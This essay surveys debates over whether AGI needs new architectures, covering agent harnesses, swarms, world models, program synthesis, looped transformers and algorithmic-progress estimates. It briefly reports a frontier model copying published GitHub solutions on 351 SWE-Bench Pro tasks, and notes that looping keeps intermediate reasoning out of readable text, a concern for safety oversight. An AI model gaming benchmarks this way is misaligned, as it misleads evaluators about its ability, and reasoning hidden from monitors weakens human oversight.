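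*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues instead that on long tasks the harness often matters more than the choice among models of similar strength. Its best example comes from SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks. In one standard harness, the six leading models scored within 4.9 points of one another. Moving Claude Opus 4.5 from that harness to Claude Code raised its score by 9.5 points, from 45.9% to 55.4%.

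Dan's team later repaired or removed 480 of the benchmark's 731 tasks. While doing so, they found that one frontier model had copied published solutions from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, on 351 tasks that it appeared to solve. After they blocked the site, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. A harness with better web access can therefore raise a score by helping the model find published answers. Nobody has shown how much of the 9.5 points came from this, if any.

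Zhang and colleagues say an experiment would refute them if it varied models and harnesses together and found more variance between models than between harnesses. Dan's experiment did this and found more variance between models. It is weak evidence against them, because the benchmark was nearly saturated and one of the three models was clearly behind the others. But together with METR's comparison, it makes the strong version of their thesis hard to believe. A bad harness can ruin a good model's performance, but the choice among competent harnesses seems to change the score by a few points in most cases.

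Vats and Golev agree with Gundlach's team that harnesses differ enormously in cost, even where they don't differ in accuracy. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the price of running a model at a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold a year, so a harness that is 100 times cheaper would be worth about two years of progress. Savings of this size let a developer run longer attempts or more of them, which can raise capability indirectly, but each harness can deliver its saving only once. Gundlach's team also cites work from 2023 that measured harnesses in compute-equivalent gain (how many times more training compute would bring the same improvement) and found a gain of about tenfold for one of them.

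### Do better models absorb the harness?

Many early harnesses scripted the model's reasoning by prompting it to write a plan, reflect on its answer or vote between several attempts. Guo and colleagues describe developers gradually building these behaviours into the model itself, by training it in interactive environments to plan, use tools and recover from errors. If this continues, much of today's agent software will be temporary, and the gains now credited to agents will come from the next model without that software.

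Some evidence supports this. In another ARC Prize test, Astra had a sandbox and wrote its own software for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and another for moving patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened on the screen. Engineers would once have had to supply most of those parts. Zhang and colleagues mention that the company Vercel raised an agent's success rate from 80% to 100% by cutting its tools from 15 to 2.

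Starace expected stronger models to depend less on the harness, but found this only on the easier questions. There, the gap between the best and worst harness shrank from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for the mid-sized Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points respectively. These larger gaps seem to be evidence against absorption, but Starace switched off every model's reasoning to control costs, so a planner and a rater may have supplied thinking that the models would normally do themselves.

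Gundlach's team expects harnesses to remain important, partly because a company that owns both a model and a harness can train the model inside the harness and adjust each to the other. Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code on one of HAL's benchmarks, but the team can't show that joint training was the reason, and METR saw no such advantage for Opus 4.5. Zhang and colleagues add that Anthropic redesigned Claude Code's parts as its models improved, rather than removing them.

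The two sides are partly talking about different things. Training can put skills such as planning, checking and knowing when to ask for help into a model's weights, but something outside a frozen model has to run commands, withhold permission and keep records. ARC Prize's table shows this difference quite well. Astra needed no advice on how to play, yet even at maximum effort it lost 36 points when the harness kept only its notes. Memory is the hardest part of the harness to replace with better training, at least while the weights stay fixed.

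### Specialists against one large model

A stronger form of the agent claim is that general intelligence will be a property of many systems together. The engineer Eric Drexler developed this idea in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*. Drexler observed that people build AI to perform services, such as translating a text or designing a part, with limited resources and a definite end. Developing new AI systems is another such service. Once AI can perform it, a collection of services can produce whatever ability it lacks. The collection could then become as general as any single mind, though no component would need to be general or have long-term goals. Drexler called this "comprehensive AI services".

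Drexler's account has since turned out to describe how people deploy AI better than how they build it. Companies sell coding, translation and research as separate services, but one general model often performs all of them, because training on a wide range of data turned out to help with each task.

Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tried to prove that specialists should win. Their paper, which they presented at the machine learning conference ICML, argues that a system of specialised agents learns far more efficiently than one large model. They start from the idea that real tasks fall into *K* distinct types. Describing an input of any kind takes a large number of dimensions, *D*, but within one type of task the inputs vary along only a few, at most *d*. After *N* training examples, the errors shrink roughly as follows:

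One large model: error ∝ *N*^(−1/*D*)

*K* specialists: error ∝ *K* × *N*^(−1/*d*)

If *D* = 20 and *d* = 5, halving the large model's error would take 2^20, or about a million, times more data, while halving the specialists' error would take only 2^5, or 32, times more. The extra factor of *K* puts the specialists at a disadvantage, but it is fixed, so they soon make up for it as the data grows.

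Nearly all of the advantage comes from the two exponents, and the comparison between them is unfair because only the specialists are given the structure of the data. Liao and colleagues assume that the large model must learn its function over the whole 20-dimensional space, even though they describe the data as occupying only small, low-dimensional regions. A flexible learner does not need examples from regions that contain no data. If a large model discovered this structure during training, its exponent would be much closer to the specialists'.

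A second argument, the "average trap", is that one set of weights has to compromise between tasks that each favour different weights. This holds for a model that is too small to do everything. But the efficiency argument that follows assumes a model large enough to fit all its training data, and such a model might do every task well without compromise. Specialists also miss what they could have learned from other tasks, because each trains on only a share of the examples.

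The system also needs a router to send each task to the right specialist. Liao and colleagues first treat the router as almost perfect, then estimate its error, which grows with the number of specialists, *K* (as the square root of *K* for a neural network). They conclude that there is an ideal number of agents, beyond which the harm from misrouting outweighs the gain from specialisation. As printed, their formula does not support this, because the term for specialisation also grows with *K*. An ideal number above one exists only if dividing the work more finely also makes each piece simpler. That is plausible for some kinds of work, but the formula leaves it out.

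They extend the argument to networks of agents that pass results to one another, where mistakes can grow. They sensibly advise putting a critic after a long chain of steps, and a vote or a check before an important decision. But the efficiency result for networks holds only if the network is well designed. They answer critics who point out that multi-agent systems often fail by saying that those systems were poorly designed. That may be true, but it makes the theory very hard to refute.

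Most of today's swarms also don't match the theory, since they consist of copies of one general model with different instructions, which share the same knowledge and blind spots. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, suggests that Einstein and Bohr together may have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred copies of Einstein would have.

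### What more agents buy

Comparisons between teams and single agents mean little unless both have the same budget. *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) tuned a single agent and a team on household tasks in a text-based simulator and allowed each the same number of model calls. Tuning raised the single agent's success rate by 9.7 points and the team's by 11.2, a difference that chance could easily explain. Even with two to three times the compute, the team only matched the single agent's 73.9% success rate.

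*SwarmBench* (2026) reports a more favourable result. It compared a swarm directed by Claude Haiku 4.5 with a single agent built on the same model, which kept revising its work until it had spent as much as the swarm. The extra spending helped the single agent, but the swarm still did better on three of four tasks. The kind of work probably explains why the results differ. In a simulated household, each action depends on the one before, so a second agent has little to do, while a research question can be split into parts that several agents investigate separately, each with a short and relevant context. *AutoSwarm* (2026) reports gains of 10 to 15 points over baseline agents on long command-line jobs, where clear hand-overs and reviews let agents build on one another's work.

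Results also depend on team size and on how agents are divided into teams. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) reports that a single team's score fell on all four tasks as it grew from 64 to 100 agents. On two of the tasks, the team of 100 did worse than the best of 100 independent agents. The best of ten separate teams of ten beat the single large team by 8% to 30%. Across twelve tasks, the best of several small teams outscored the best of the same total number of independent agents by 10% with 10 agents and by 27% with 100. The advantage was largest on tasks where a single agent rarely succeeds. On a task that involved formalising mathematics, the best of 100 independent agents scored 19 out of 100 and the best team scored 55.

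Members of a small team can correct and extend one another's work while separate teams keep exploring different ideas, two benefits that are hard to get at once. *Agentic Swarms Discover Enhanchment of Fractional Chern Insulator Gaps* (2026) reports that a swarm beat isolated agents with the same brief, quota and tools in a physics search, and credits similar mechanisms for its success.

Agents also cooperate better after training together. In *s³* (2026), each agent held information that the others needed, and the swarm had to combine it. Swarms whose members shared a reward succeeded 93% of the time. When each agent was rewarded only for its own correct answer, the rate was 13%, and copying the behaviour of successful swarms raised it to 35%. The cooperative agents also sent fewer messages. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* reports that OpenAI now trains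 some models alongside other agents and gives them tools to message each other. Earlier attempts relied on fixed hierarchies designed by people. Like planning, teamwork is therefore moving from the harness into the model, which makes it harder to credit the result to agent software.

The best-known success of an agent swarm is OpenAI's proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down. This was one of six Millennium Prize Problems still open, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked at the same time, exchanged 2.7 million messages and wrote roughly 130 billion tokens, reaching the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. A group of nearly 100 agents had already resolved a related question about the Euler equations, which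 describe fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours.

Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars". Willison, a software developer, calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it attempted would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. Navier–Stokes would account for about $6.5 million of that.

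It is hard to tell how much the number of agents contributed to the proof. OpenAI used an unreleased model that it describes as significantly more capable than Astra, and replaced it with a further trained version during the run. Staff assigned different versions of the problem to different groups, moved agents from other problems after the Euler result, and used Codex to pass the most useful insights between groups. Noam Brown, who leads much of this work at OpenAI, said, "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent". Understanding AI reports that Brown had no evidence that the proof needed 10,000 agents and thought 1,000 might have done nearly as well. OpenAI had not tested this because of the expense.

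Economists describe the speedup from a larger team with an exponent λ, where *n* workers finish a job *n*^λ times faster than one. A λ of 1 means the work divides perfectly, and a lower value means that workers get in one another's way. Toby Ord estimates λ at 0.5 to 0.7 for swarms of GPT-5.6 Sol, about the same as for teams of people. At those values, 10,000 agents would work between 100 and 630 times faster than one. A single agent would then have needed between one and six years for the 88-hour proof, and the swarm used 16 to 100 times as many agent-hours as that single agent would have. These figures assume that the newer model's swarms behave like Sol's and that one agent could stay on course for years, which is doubtful given how much models lose when their memory fails.

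The writer Ramez Naam argued in October 2026 that adding more agents mostly provides speed. He ranks types of diminishing returns by how quickly they flatten. Under a power law, output grows as the input raised to some exponent. Doubling the output takes four times the input at an exponent of 0.5, and 1,024 times at 0.1. Logarithmic returns flatten faster, with each tenfold increase in input adding the same fixed amount of output, and some curves flatten faster still. Naam concludes that experiments with larger teams of agents show logarithmic or flatter returns when they measure how hard a problem the agents can solve. He contrasts this with a well-known model of runaway AI progress, in which twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers.

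One of Naam's figures comes from OpenAI, where token use per researcher rose 124-fold while the number of experiments each researcher ran rose only 1.6-fold. If experiments scale as a power of token use, the exponent is about 0.1. These figures are weak evidence about swarms, though, because researchers use tokens for many things besides running experiments, and the number of experiments also depends on the supply of chips.

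Anthropic's results with Claude Opus 5.5 fit Naam's argument better. According to Understanding AI, most of the gain came from going from one agent to ten. With two hours to work, 100 agents were far ahead of 10 or 30, but the smaller groups caught up when they had more time. Yet a study by Microsoft Research and the University of California, Berkeley found tasks on which teams beat single agents that had ample time and resources, and one task that only the team finished. The results for parallel teams also complicate Naam's case, because they suggest that some of the flattening comes from poor organisation. Some also comes from the tests, because scores cannot rise past the maximum. Naam admits that he has less data than he would like, and his extrapolation from about 100 agents to a billion is far bolder than his reading of the experiments.

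The economist Noah Smith, who republished the essay, was unsure how much the limits of swarms matter while the models inside them keep improving so quickly. A swarm that runs AI experiments doesn't become smarter by doing so, but its speed may help produce a smarter model sooner. Brown thought AI research could become three times as fast, but did not expect it to become a hundred times as fast soon.

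Trammell explains why such an acceleration has a ceiling at any given time. Some experiments have to wait for the results of others, and a million researchers are useful only if they can find a million different things to do and combine what they learn. Better tools for dividing and merging work raise the ceiling, but someone has to invent them. Trammell suggests measuring the ceiling directly by giving increasingly large groups of agents the same research problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and recording how far each group gets in a fixed time.

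## What would a new architecture have to supply?

A better harness or a larger swarm doesn't change the weights of the underlying model. People who expect AGI to need a new architecture think some abilities must come from the model itself. They tend to list continual learning, lasting memory, learning from few examples, planning over long periods, and a world model, which is an internal model of how an environment changes that a system can use to plan. The systems of 2026 have come much closer to some of these abilities than to others.

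### What current systems can and cannot do

Continual learning is the widest gap. A new employee who mishandles an invoice in March will usually get it right in April, but a frozen model will repeat the mistake unless its harness saved a note about it and retrieves that note in time. Jerry Tworek, who led work on reasoning models at OpenAI before leaving in January 2026, has argued that a model has no good way to update its knowledge when it fails.

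Memory within a single job is less of a problem, as Astra showed by scoring nearly perfectly on ARC-AGI-3 with its earlier reasoning intact. But according to Huxiu's *Transformer奠基人Noam Shazeer离开Google加入OpenAI，担任架构研究负责人* (2026), a Google DeepMind paper argues that transformers are poor at maintaining an internal state that keeps changing, and that reasoning over a long text resembles leafing through old notes. To keep a running total, for example, a transformer has to look back over the earlier entries instead of carrying only the total forward.

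There is now much stronger evidence that AI can learn from few examples. In ARC Prize's more favourable set-up, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels and 51.7% fewer on average. But AI still seems to need far more practice than people to learn physical skills. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an overview from the AI news site Transformer, contrasts the 50 supervised hours that a teenager in Florida must drive with the more than 200 million miles driven by Waymo's driverless taxis. At 30 miles an hour, 50 hours is 1,500 miles, so Waymo's cars have covered over 130,000 times the distance. The comparison somewhat overstates people's advantage, because the teenager has already spent sixteen years learning to see and move.

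Astra also built world models of a kind. ARC Prize found that Astra's notes recorded each game's mechanics as logical rules, with a shorthand it had invented for positions and planned moves. But the rules of a busy kitchen would not fit into a page of notes the way the rules of those games did.

Long-range planning remains weak, even according to people with reason to say otherwise. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defends language models against their critics in The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back*, but concedes that they "seem much worse than people" on very long tasks requiring good judgment.

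### LeCun's proposal: predict a summary of the future

Yann LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded AMI Labs to build world models. The company raised $1.03 billion at a $3.5 billion valuation before it had a product, according to LeMagIT's *Modèles monde*. He was still calling language models a dead end at a conference in July 2026, according to Dina (2026) in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*.

LeCun's design, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), compresses each observation into a short list of numbers, called an embedding, and predicts the next embedding instead of the next image. A system that predicts images must account for every pixel, including the flutter of each leaf on a tree, but an embedding can leave out such unpredictable details.

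Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, describe a simple working version that LeCun helped to write. An encoder turns the video frame at time *t* into an embedding *z*ₜ. A predictor takes *z*ₜ and an action, such as a movement of a robot arm, and produces a guess *ẑ*ₜ₊₁ at the embedding of the next frame. Training minimises

loss = ‖*ẑ*ₜ₊₁ − *z*ₜ₊₁‖² + λ × SIGReg(*Z*)

The first term is the squared distance between the predicted embedding and the next frame's actual embedding. Used alone, it allows collapse, in which the encoder gives every frame the same embedding, making every prediction perfect but useless. The second term, with a weight λ of 0.1, prevents this by projecting a batch of embeddings, *Z*, onto 1,024 random directions and penalising the encoder when the values along them depart from a bell curve. Identical embeddings would all have the same value along any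 given direction, so the penalty would be large.

To plan, the system encodes an image of the present and an image of the goal. Without moving, it runs many sequences of actions through the predictor and chooses the one whose predicted final embedding is closest to the goal's. Prediction errors build up over a long sequence, so it carries out only the first few actions before taking a new image and replanning.

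LeWorldModel has 15 million parameters, trains on one GPU in a few hours and plans up to 48 times faster than systems built on large pretrained vision models, but it is slightly less accurate. In the comparison in *UniJEPA* (2026), it succeeded on 68.9% of planning tasks, against 71.2% for Meta's larger V-JEPA 2 and 75.8% for UniJEPA itself.

*LeWAM* (Fu, Siebert and colleagues, 2026) improved on LeWorldModel by training one network of about 17 million parameters both to predict the consequences of actions and to propose actions, so that the search starts from sensible movements instead of random ones. Across ten simulated tasks, with goals mostly 25 steps away, LeWAM succeeded 93.5% of the time, compared with 50.9% for LeWorldModel. On four of those tasks with the goal moved to 100 steps away, LeWAM succeeded 46.2% of the time and LeWorldModel 10.9%. So the architecture that is supposed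 to bring long-range planning also has trouble with it, although the improvement from LeWorldModel to LeWAM is encouraging.

There is also theoretical support, but it depends on how the training data is collected. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026) describes a theorem by Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero about when a JEPA recovers the hidden variables of a scene, such as an object's position and speed. Within a broad class of simple worlds, the guarantee holds only if those variables follow a bell curve, which in practice means that the training data must explore the possibilities evenly. On a simulated two-joint arm, embeddings learned from even exploration accounted for about 95% of the variation in the true joint angles, but embeddings learned from a controller pursuing goals never accounted for more than half. Useful robots pursue goals most of the time, so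 the guarantee would often not apply to the data they generate.

The central idea has held up better than the guarantee. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a review of world models, cites evidence that learning to predict, rather than to reconstruct images, makes the internal representations of video models useful for choosing actions.

Scale is the main unknown. LeWorldModel and LeWAM are roughly 60,000 times smaller than a model with a trillion parameters, and V-JEPA 2, whose encoder has about 1 billion, is about 1,000 times smaller. The largest recent JEPA in LeMagIT's account, a vision-and-language model called VL-JEPA, has 1.6 billion. It matched models with 2 billion parameters on visual understanding and needed 2.85 times fewer decoding operations, a gain in efficiency more than in ability. Much also depends on whether cognitive work requires a model of the physical world. Altman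 accepts that world models matter for robots. Advocates of world models think they would also help with office work, since entering a new market also means predicting what an action will cause. But Transformer notes that simulating actions this way still works only for fairly short, specific tasks.

### Chollet's proposal: search for a program

ARC puzzles of the first two generations show three to five pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. A program synthesis system searches for a program that reproduces every example, then runs it on a new grid. Three examples can be enough to find the right program. If the system saves the programs it finds, it can reuse them later, which would also provide a form of continual learning.

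The difficulty is the size of the search. With 100 basic operations, there are 10 billion possible five-step programs. If a neural network could narrow each step to the five most likely operations, 3,125 programs would remain, and a computer could check them all quickly. François Chollet has long favoured this combination of learned intuition and exact search.

Language models turned out to be good at supplying the intuition. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 82 approaches, reports that the company Poetiq scored 54% on ARC-AGI-2, at about $30 a task, by having Google's Gemini 3 Pro write programs and revise them repeatedly. The survey describes this kind of loop, where a system proposes an answer, checks it and tries again, as what the best entries of 2025 had in common. Chollet seems to have been right about the method but wrong to call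 language models a dead end, since they now write the programs.

Very small networks have also done surprisingly well on these puzzles. The Tiny Recursive Model, with 7 million parameters, keeps a draft answer and a working state, and runs the same network over both repeatedly to improve the draft. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1. CompressARC has only 76,000 parameters and starts from scratch on each puzzle, looking for the shortest description that accounts for the examples. It scored between 20% and 34%, depending on the set of puzzles. These results support Joscha Bach's suspicion that intelligence could be far more compact than today's models. They don't show that compact networks can be general, because neither does anything outside puzzles of this sort.

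### Loops and running summaries

To think longer, a reasoning model has to write more words, and each word reduces a rich internal state to a single choice from a vocabulary. Looped transformers do more computation before each choice by running the same layers more than once. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, explains the method with Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters. It passes its input through 22 layers and then through the same 22 again, so it performs 44 layers of computation while storing the weights of 22. Ouro-Thinking, with 2.6 billion parameters, runs 48 layers four times.

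The savings from looped models are less clear than the press coverage suggests. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future*, cites studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Raschka points out that two passes through 22 layers take about as much computation as one pass through 44, so the direct saving is in memory. Models can save computation by letting easy words leave the loop early, as a 2025 design called Mixture-of-Recursions does. It lost to an ordinary transformer at the smallest size tested but often won at larger sizes, although the difference became slight with the largest training budgets.

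Astra may be the first very large model to use loops. Kahn, following an article in The Information, reports that part of its network does. OpenAI has not confirmed this. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said only that the depth of computation in its frontier models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Several OpenAI researchers also said that the company had limited looping to keep the model's reasoning legible, which suggests that the model uses some. Safety researchers care about looping because a loop's intermediate results never appear as text, so people can't read them to check what the model is doing. Raschka thinks Astra probably has loops but credits most of its improvement to better training methods and data.

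State-space networks change how a model remembers. Because a transformer looks back over the whole text at every word, doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the total work. A state-space network instead carries a summary, *h*, of fixed size:

*h*ₜ = *A* *h*ₜ₋₁ + *B* *x*ₜ

Here *x*ₜ is the new word, and the matrices *A* and *B* determine how much of the old summary to keep and what to add. The work per word stays the same however long the text becomes. Newer versions such as Mamba adjust what they keep according to the word they are reading. A summary of fixed size must eventually lose details, so developers usually combine these layers with some ordinary attention. Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* names Jamba and Qwen3-Next as hybrids already in production, with about three times the throughput.

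### Letting the weights change

Test-time training is the most direct attempt to let a model learn while people use it. The model continues training on the examples in front of it before it answers. Vahdati and colleagues credit this method for the 53.5% that the leading open-source team scored on ARC-AGI-1 in 2024, after most approaches had stayed below 20% for five years. The updated weights help with the current puzzle, but a continual learner would also have to retain what it learned as it trained on later ones.

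That is hard because of catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task overwrites what a network knew about old ones. A method that DeepMind researchers published in 2017 shows both the usual remedy and its limits. It adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

loss = new-task loss + (λ/2) × Σ *F*ᵢ (*θ*ᵢ − *θ*ᵢ*)²

For each weight *i*, *θ*ᵢ* is its value after the old task and *F*ᵢ estimates how much the old task depends on it. The method makes important weights harder to change and leaves the rest free to learn. The tests used handwritten digits and Atari games, with networks that are tiny by present standards. Protecting each task leaves the network less capacity to learn the next one. A company using this method in a commercial model would also have to either store separate changes for each customer or let one customer's data affect another's answers.

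Retrieval avoids all this by updating text stored outside the model instead of changing its weights. Genewein and colleagues think it could give a model almost unlimited, updatable memory. Retrieval helps with facts, but a skill such as driving can't be fully captured in a document for the model to look up.

### Evolutions and shifts

The table sorts these proposals by Genewein and colleagues' distinction between evolutions, which large teams already pursue with full-sized models, and true paradigm shifts.

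| Proposal | Largest tests | Evolution or shift |
|---|---|---|
| JEPA | About 1 billion parameters for planning (V-JEPA 2), 1.6 billion for vision and language | Shift, if it replaces the prediction of words |
| Program synthesis | Frontier language models as the program writers | Evolution in that form, shift if search replaces most of the training |
| Small recursive networks | 7 million parameters | Shift |
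| Looped transformers | About 3 billion parameters in open models, possibly Astra | Evolution |
| State-space hybrids | Production models | Evolution |
| Test-time training | Up to 8 billion parameters in ARC competitions | Evolution |

The line between the two columns, evolutions and shifts, can move because the definition depends partly on who is working on a problem. Genewein and colleagues list internal world models among the evolutions, but give explicit world models as an example of what a shift might bring. If AMI Labs trained a JEPA at the scale of a frontier language model and others copied it, the idea would move from shift to evolution, even though its mathematics had stayed the same.

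A second way to draw the line is by the size of the gain. If looping saved as much computation as the studies Kahn cites suggest, it would multiply efficiency by 2 to 10. Algorithms already improve about threefold a year, so the gain would be valuable but well within the existing trend, equal to between eight months and two years of ordinary progress.

Continual learning and memory, the two abilities most often called missing, therefore have candidate solutions that modify a transformer instead of replacing it. A new architecture seems likelier to matter for learning physical skills from little experience, where more text has not closed the gap. Genewein and colleagues expect researchers to turn to new architectures mainly once modifying existing ones stops producing gains. The models of 2026 have given them little reason to do so yet.

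### What the critics and Altman actually said

The sceptics' best-known phrase comes from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. He described 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, and said that it was now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers", as Transformer quotes him. He expects the missing ideas to need large machines as well. LeCun and Chollet each name the design they want, but here Sutskever says only that a new one is needed.

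Gary Marcus has argued since 2022 that scaling alone would not produce AGI and that the field needs new architectures. He found apparent support from an unlikely source, Sam Altman. *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling* quotes Altman telling an audience, "I bet there is another new architecture to find". Altman expected it to be as big an advance as the transformer was over LSTMs, the recurrent networks it replaced.

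The original is a recorded talk, almost certainly the one Altman gave on 14 February 2026 at TreeHacks, a student programming competition at Stanford. The Stanford Daily's *Sam Altman projects AGI development, AI integration at TreeHacks* (2026) leaves out the remark, but the rest of the talk, as it reports it, makes Marcus's reading hard to defend. Altman told second-year students that they would graduate into a world with AGI in it. He praised the scaling of deep learning and described its discovery as something like a new law of physics. In the sentence about architecture, he went on to advise looking for a breakthrough with AI's help. He was predicting a further large gain, but he didn't say that AGI required it.

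His later statements fit this reading. Speaking at Stanford again, he called betting against the scaling of language models "quite misguided". In December, according to ETV Bharat's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026), he said he expected progress to accelerate again in 2027. OpenAI is nonetheless funding the search for a new architecture. Huxiu reports that in June 2026 OpenAI hired Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, to lead its architecture research. Google had spent about $2.7 billion to bring him back less than two years earlier.

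### The sceptics' record on the ARC tests

Chollet created ARC-AGI-1 in 2019 because he thought that models could pass the tests of the time by absorbing enough data, without being able to handle new problems. He expected scaling not to help much with his puzzles, and for five years he was right, as scores stayed below 20% while language models grew enormously. OpenAI's o3 scored much higher at the end of 2024, at about $4,500 a puzzle. By early 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% for under $12 a puzzle, and Gemini 3 Deep Think passed 96%.

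Both sides can cite this result as evidence. Larger pretraining runs alone had failed, and success came from test-time compute, which Vahdati and colleagues treat as support for Chollet's view that AGI needs different architectures. But o3 was a language model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length, which is a different architecture only in the broadest sense of the word.

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with puzzles that had several dependent steps and were designed to defeat brute-force search. The best competition entry that year scored 24% under tight limits on computing power, after training on hundreds of thousands of synthetic examples. The survey, published in March 2026, found that every kind of system did two to three times worse on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1, and concluded that this revealed fundamental limits on their ability to combine rules.

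The survey's own figures already cast doubt on that conclusion. Gemini 3 Deep Think fell only from 96% to 84.6%, and its cost per task less than doubled, from $7.17 to $13.62. The survey's claim that people solve every puzzle refers to panels of experts, while individual test-takers averaged 60% on ARC-AGI-2, well below Deep Think. The evidence still supports a narrower finding about efficiency, since the scores of small systems on a fixed budget did drop steeply.

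The survey was out of date on ARC-AGI-3 within months. It listed interactive learning as unsolved, and the best system had scored 12.58% in a six-game preview. ARC Prize launched the full version in March 2026, and by September Astra had scored 62.7% even in the harness that suited it less. ARC Prize also reported that one of its predictions was wrong. It had expected AI to need far more exploration than people even in games it could solve, but found that once a frontier model understood a game's mechanics, it generally played about as efficiently as a person. The first ARC-AGI test lasted five years, the second about one year and the third six months.

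ARC Prize had said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it was not changing its standard when it declined to declare AGI in September. It now wants to test open-ended invention and whether AI can improve itself. LeCun's objection never depended on these games. He argued at a computer vision conference that language and tokens alone will never get AI into the physical world, in a talk that Leiphone's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲* covered three weeks after Astra's release. Marcus can still say that scaling has not produced AGI, which is true by most definitions.

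These replies are reasonable, but the sceptics concede a good deal in making them. In 2024 they claimed that language models could not solve simple problems they had never seen. Their remaining claim in late 2026 is about the physical world, open-ended goals and lasting learning, and it is much harder to test with a puzzle that a person can solve in ten minutes.

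## Has progress so far come from a few breakthroughs or from many small steps?

The transformer, which began to replace the LSTM in 2017, is a precedent for people who expect a new architecture to bring AGI. But models have also grown enormously since then, and engineers have refined nearly every part of them, so it is unclear how much of the progress came from the transformer itself.

Researchers compare such different improvements by converting each into compute. Suppose the old method needs 10^22 FLOP to reach a certain loss on new text and the new method needs 2 × 10^21. The new method has a compute-equivalent gain of 5, because the old one needs five times as much compute to match it. If a second improvement has a gain of 2, the two together would have a gain of 10 if their effects multiplied, but in practice the combined gain is often much smaller.

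### An estimate of 22,000

The best-known estimate of total algorithmic progress comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which fitted a scaling law to results for 231 models published between 2012 and 2023. In this law, each parameter and each training token becomes more effective every year at a constant rate. The compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. From 2014 to 2023, that rate compounds to about a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency, while physical compute grew roughly a million-fold.

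Ho and colleagues also used Shapley values to divide credit for the improvement between larger scale and better algorithms. A factor's Shapley value is the average of what it adds across every order in which the factors could be introduced. By this measure, scale accounted for 60% to 95% of the improvement and algorithms for 5% to 40%.

Most readers took the 22,000-fold gain in compute efficiency to be the combined result of many small improvements, and the paper's other figures lend support to this reading. It estimates the transformer's gain at 7.2 (with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7) and that of the Chinchilla recipe for balancing model size and text at 2 to 4. Dividing 22,000 by 7.2 and then by 3 leaves about 1,000, so lesser improvements would have had to halve the required compute ten times. But the team never observed a gain of even 10,000 in its data, and it warned that some improvements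 might help only at large scale. Its preferred formula still made efficiency depend only on the date.

### Looking for the small steps

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find those improvements by experiment. (This study is separate from the comparison of harnesses by Gundlach, Brown and colleagues.) They ran ablations on a small modern transformer, replacing one component at a time with an older version and measuring how much more compute the model needed to reach the same penalty. The components included the formula each artificial neuron applies, the way the network marks word order, the rescaling of signals between layers, and the optimiser, which is the rule that updates the weights.

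Most of the changes had gains below 2, and the choice of learning-rate schedule made almost no difference. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from replacing the LSTM, predicts a total of 21.7, but the team measured a gain of 7.9 when it compared the complete modern transformer with the LSTM. The modern parts depend on one another, so removing one from a network built around the others does more harm than leaving it out of an older design.

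The team then added generous estimates from other research for better data, better tokenisers (which split text into tokens) and mixture-of-experts designs, which send each token through only part of the network. That brought the total to about 76, still about 290 times smaller than 22,000.

Most of the missing factor appeared when the team varied the scale. It trained transformers of 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 million to 20.5 million, and fitted the penalty above an assumed floor of 1.9:

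Transformer: *L* − 1.9 = 86.2 / *F*^0.093

LSTM: *L* − 1.9 = 39.7 / *F*^0.067

The transformer's larger exponent means that its lead widens with compute. To keep up, an LSTM's compute must grow as the transformer's compute raised to the power 0.093 / 0.067, or about 1.39. Ten times more compute for the transformer then takes about 24 times more for the LSTM, and the transformer's gain rises 2.4-fold. In the experiments the gain was 7.9 at an easy penalty and 29 at a harder one. At the compute typical of 2017 it would be about 77, and the team extended the same lines to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, its figure for 2023:

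| Improvement | Gain at 2023 compute | Logarithm (base 10) | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 | 2.55 | 72% |
| Chinchilla recipe | 3.7 | 0.57 | 16% |
| All other improvements counted | 2.6 | 0.41 | 12% |
| Together | 3,360 | 3.53 | 100% |

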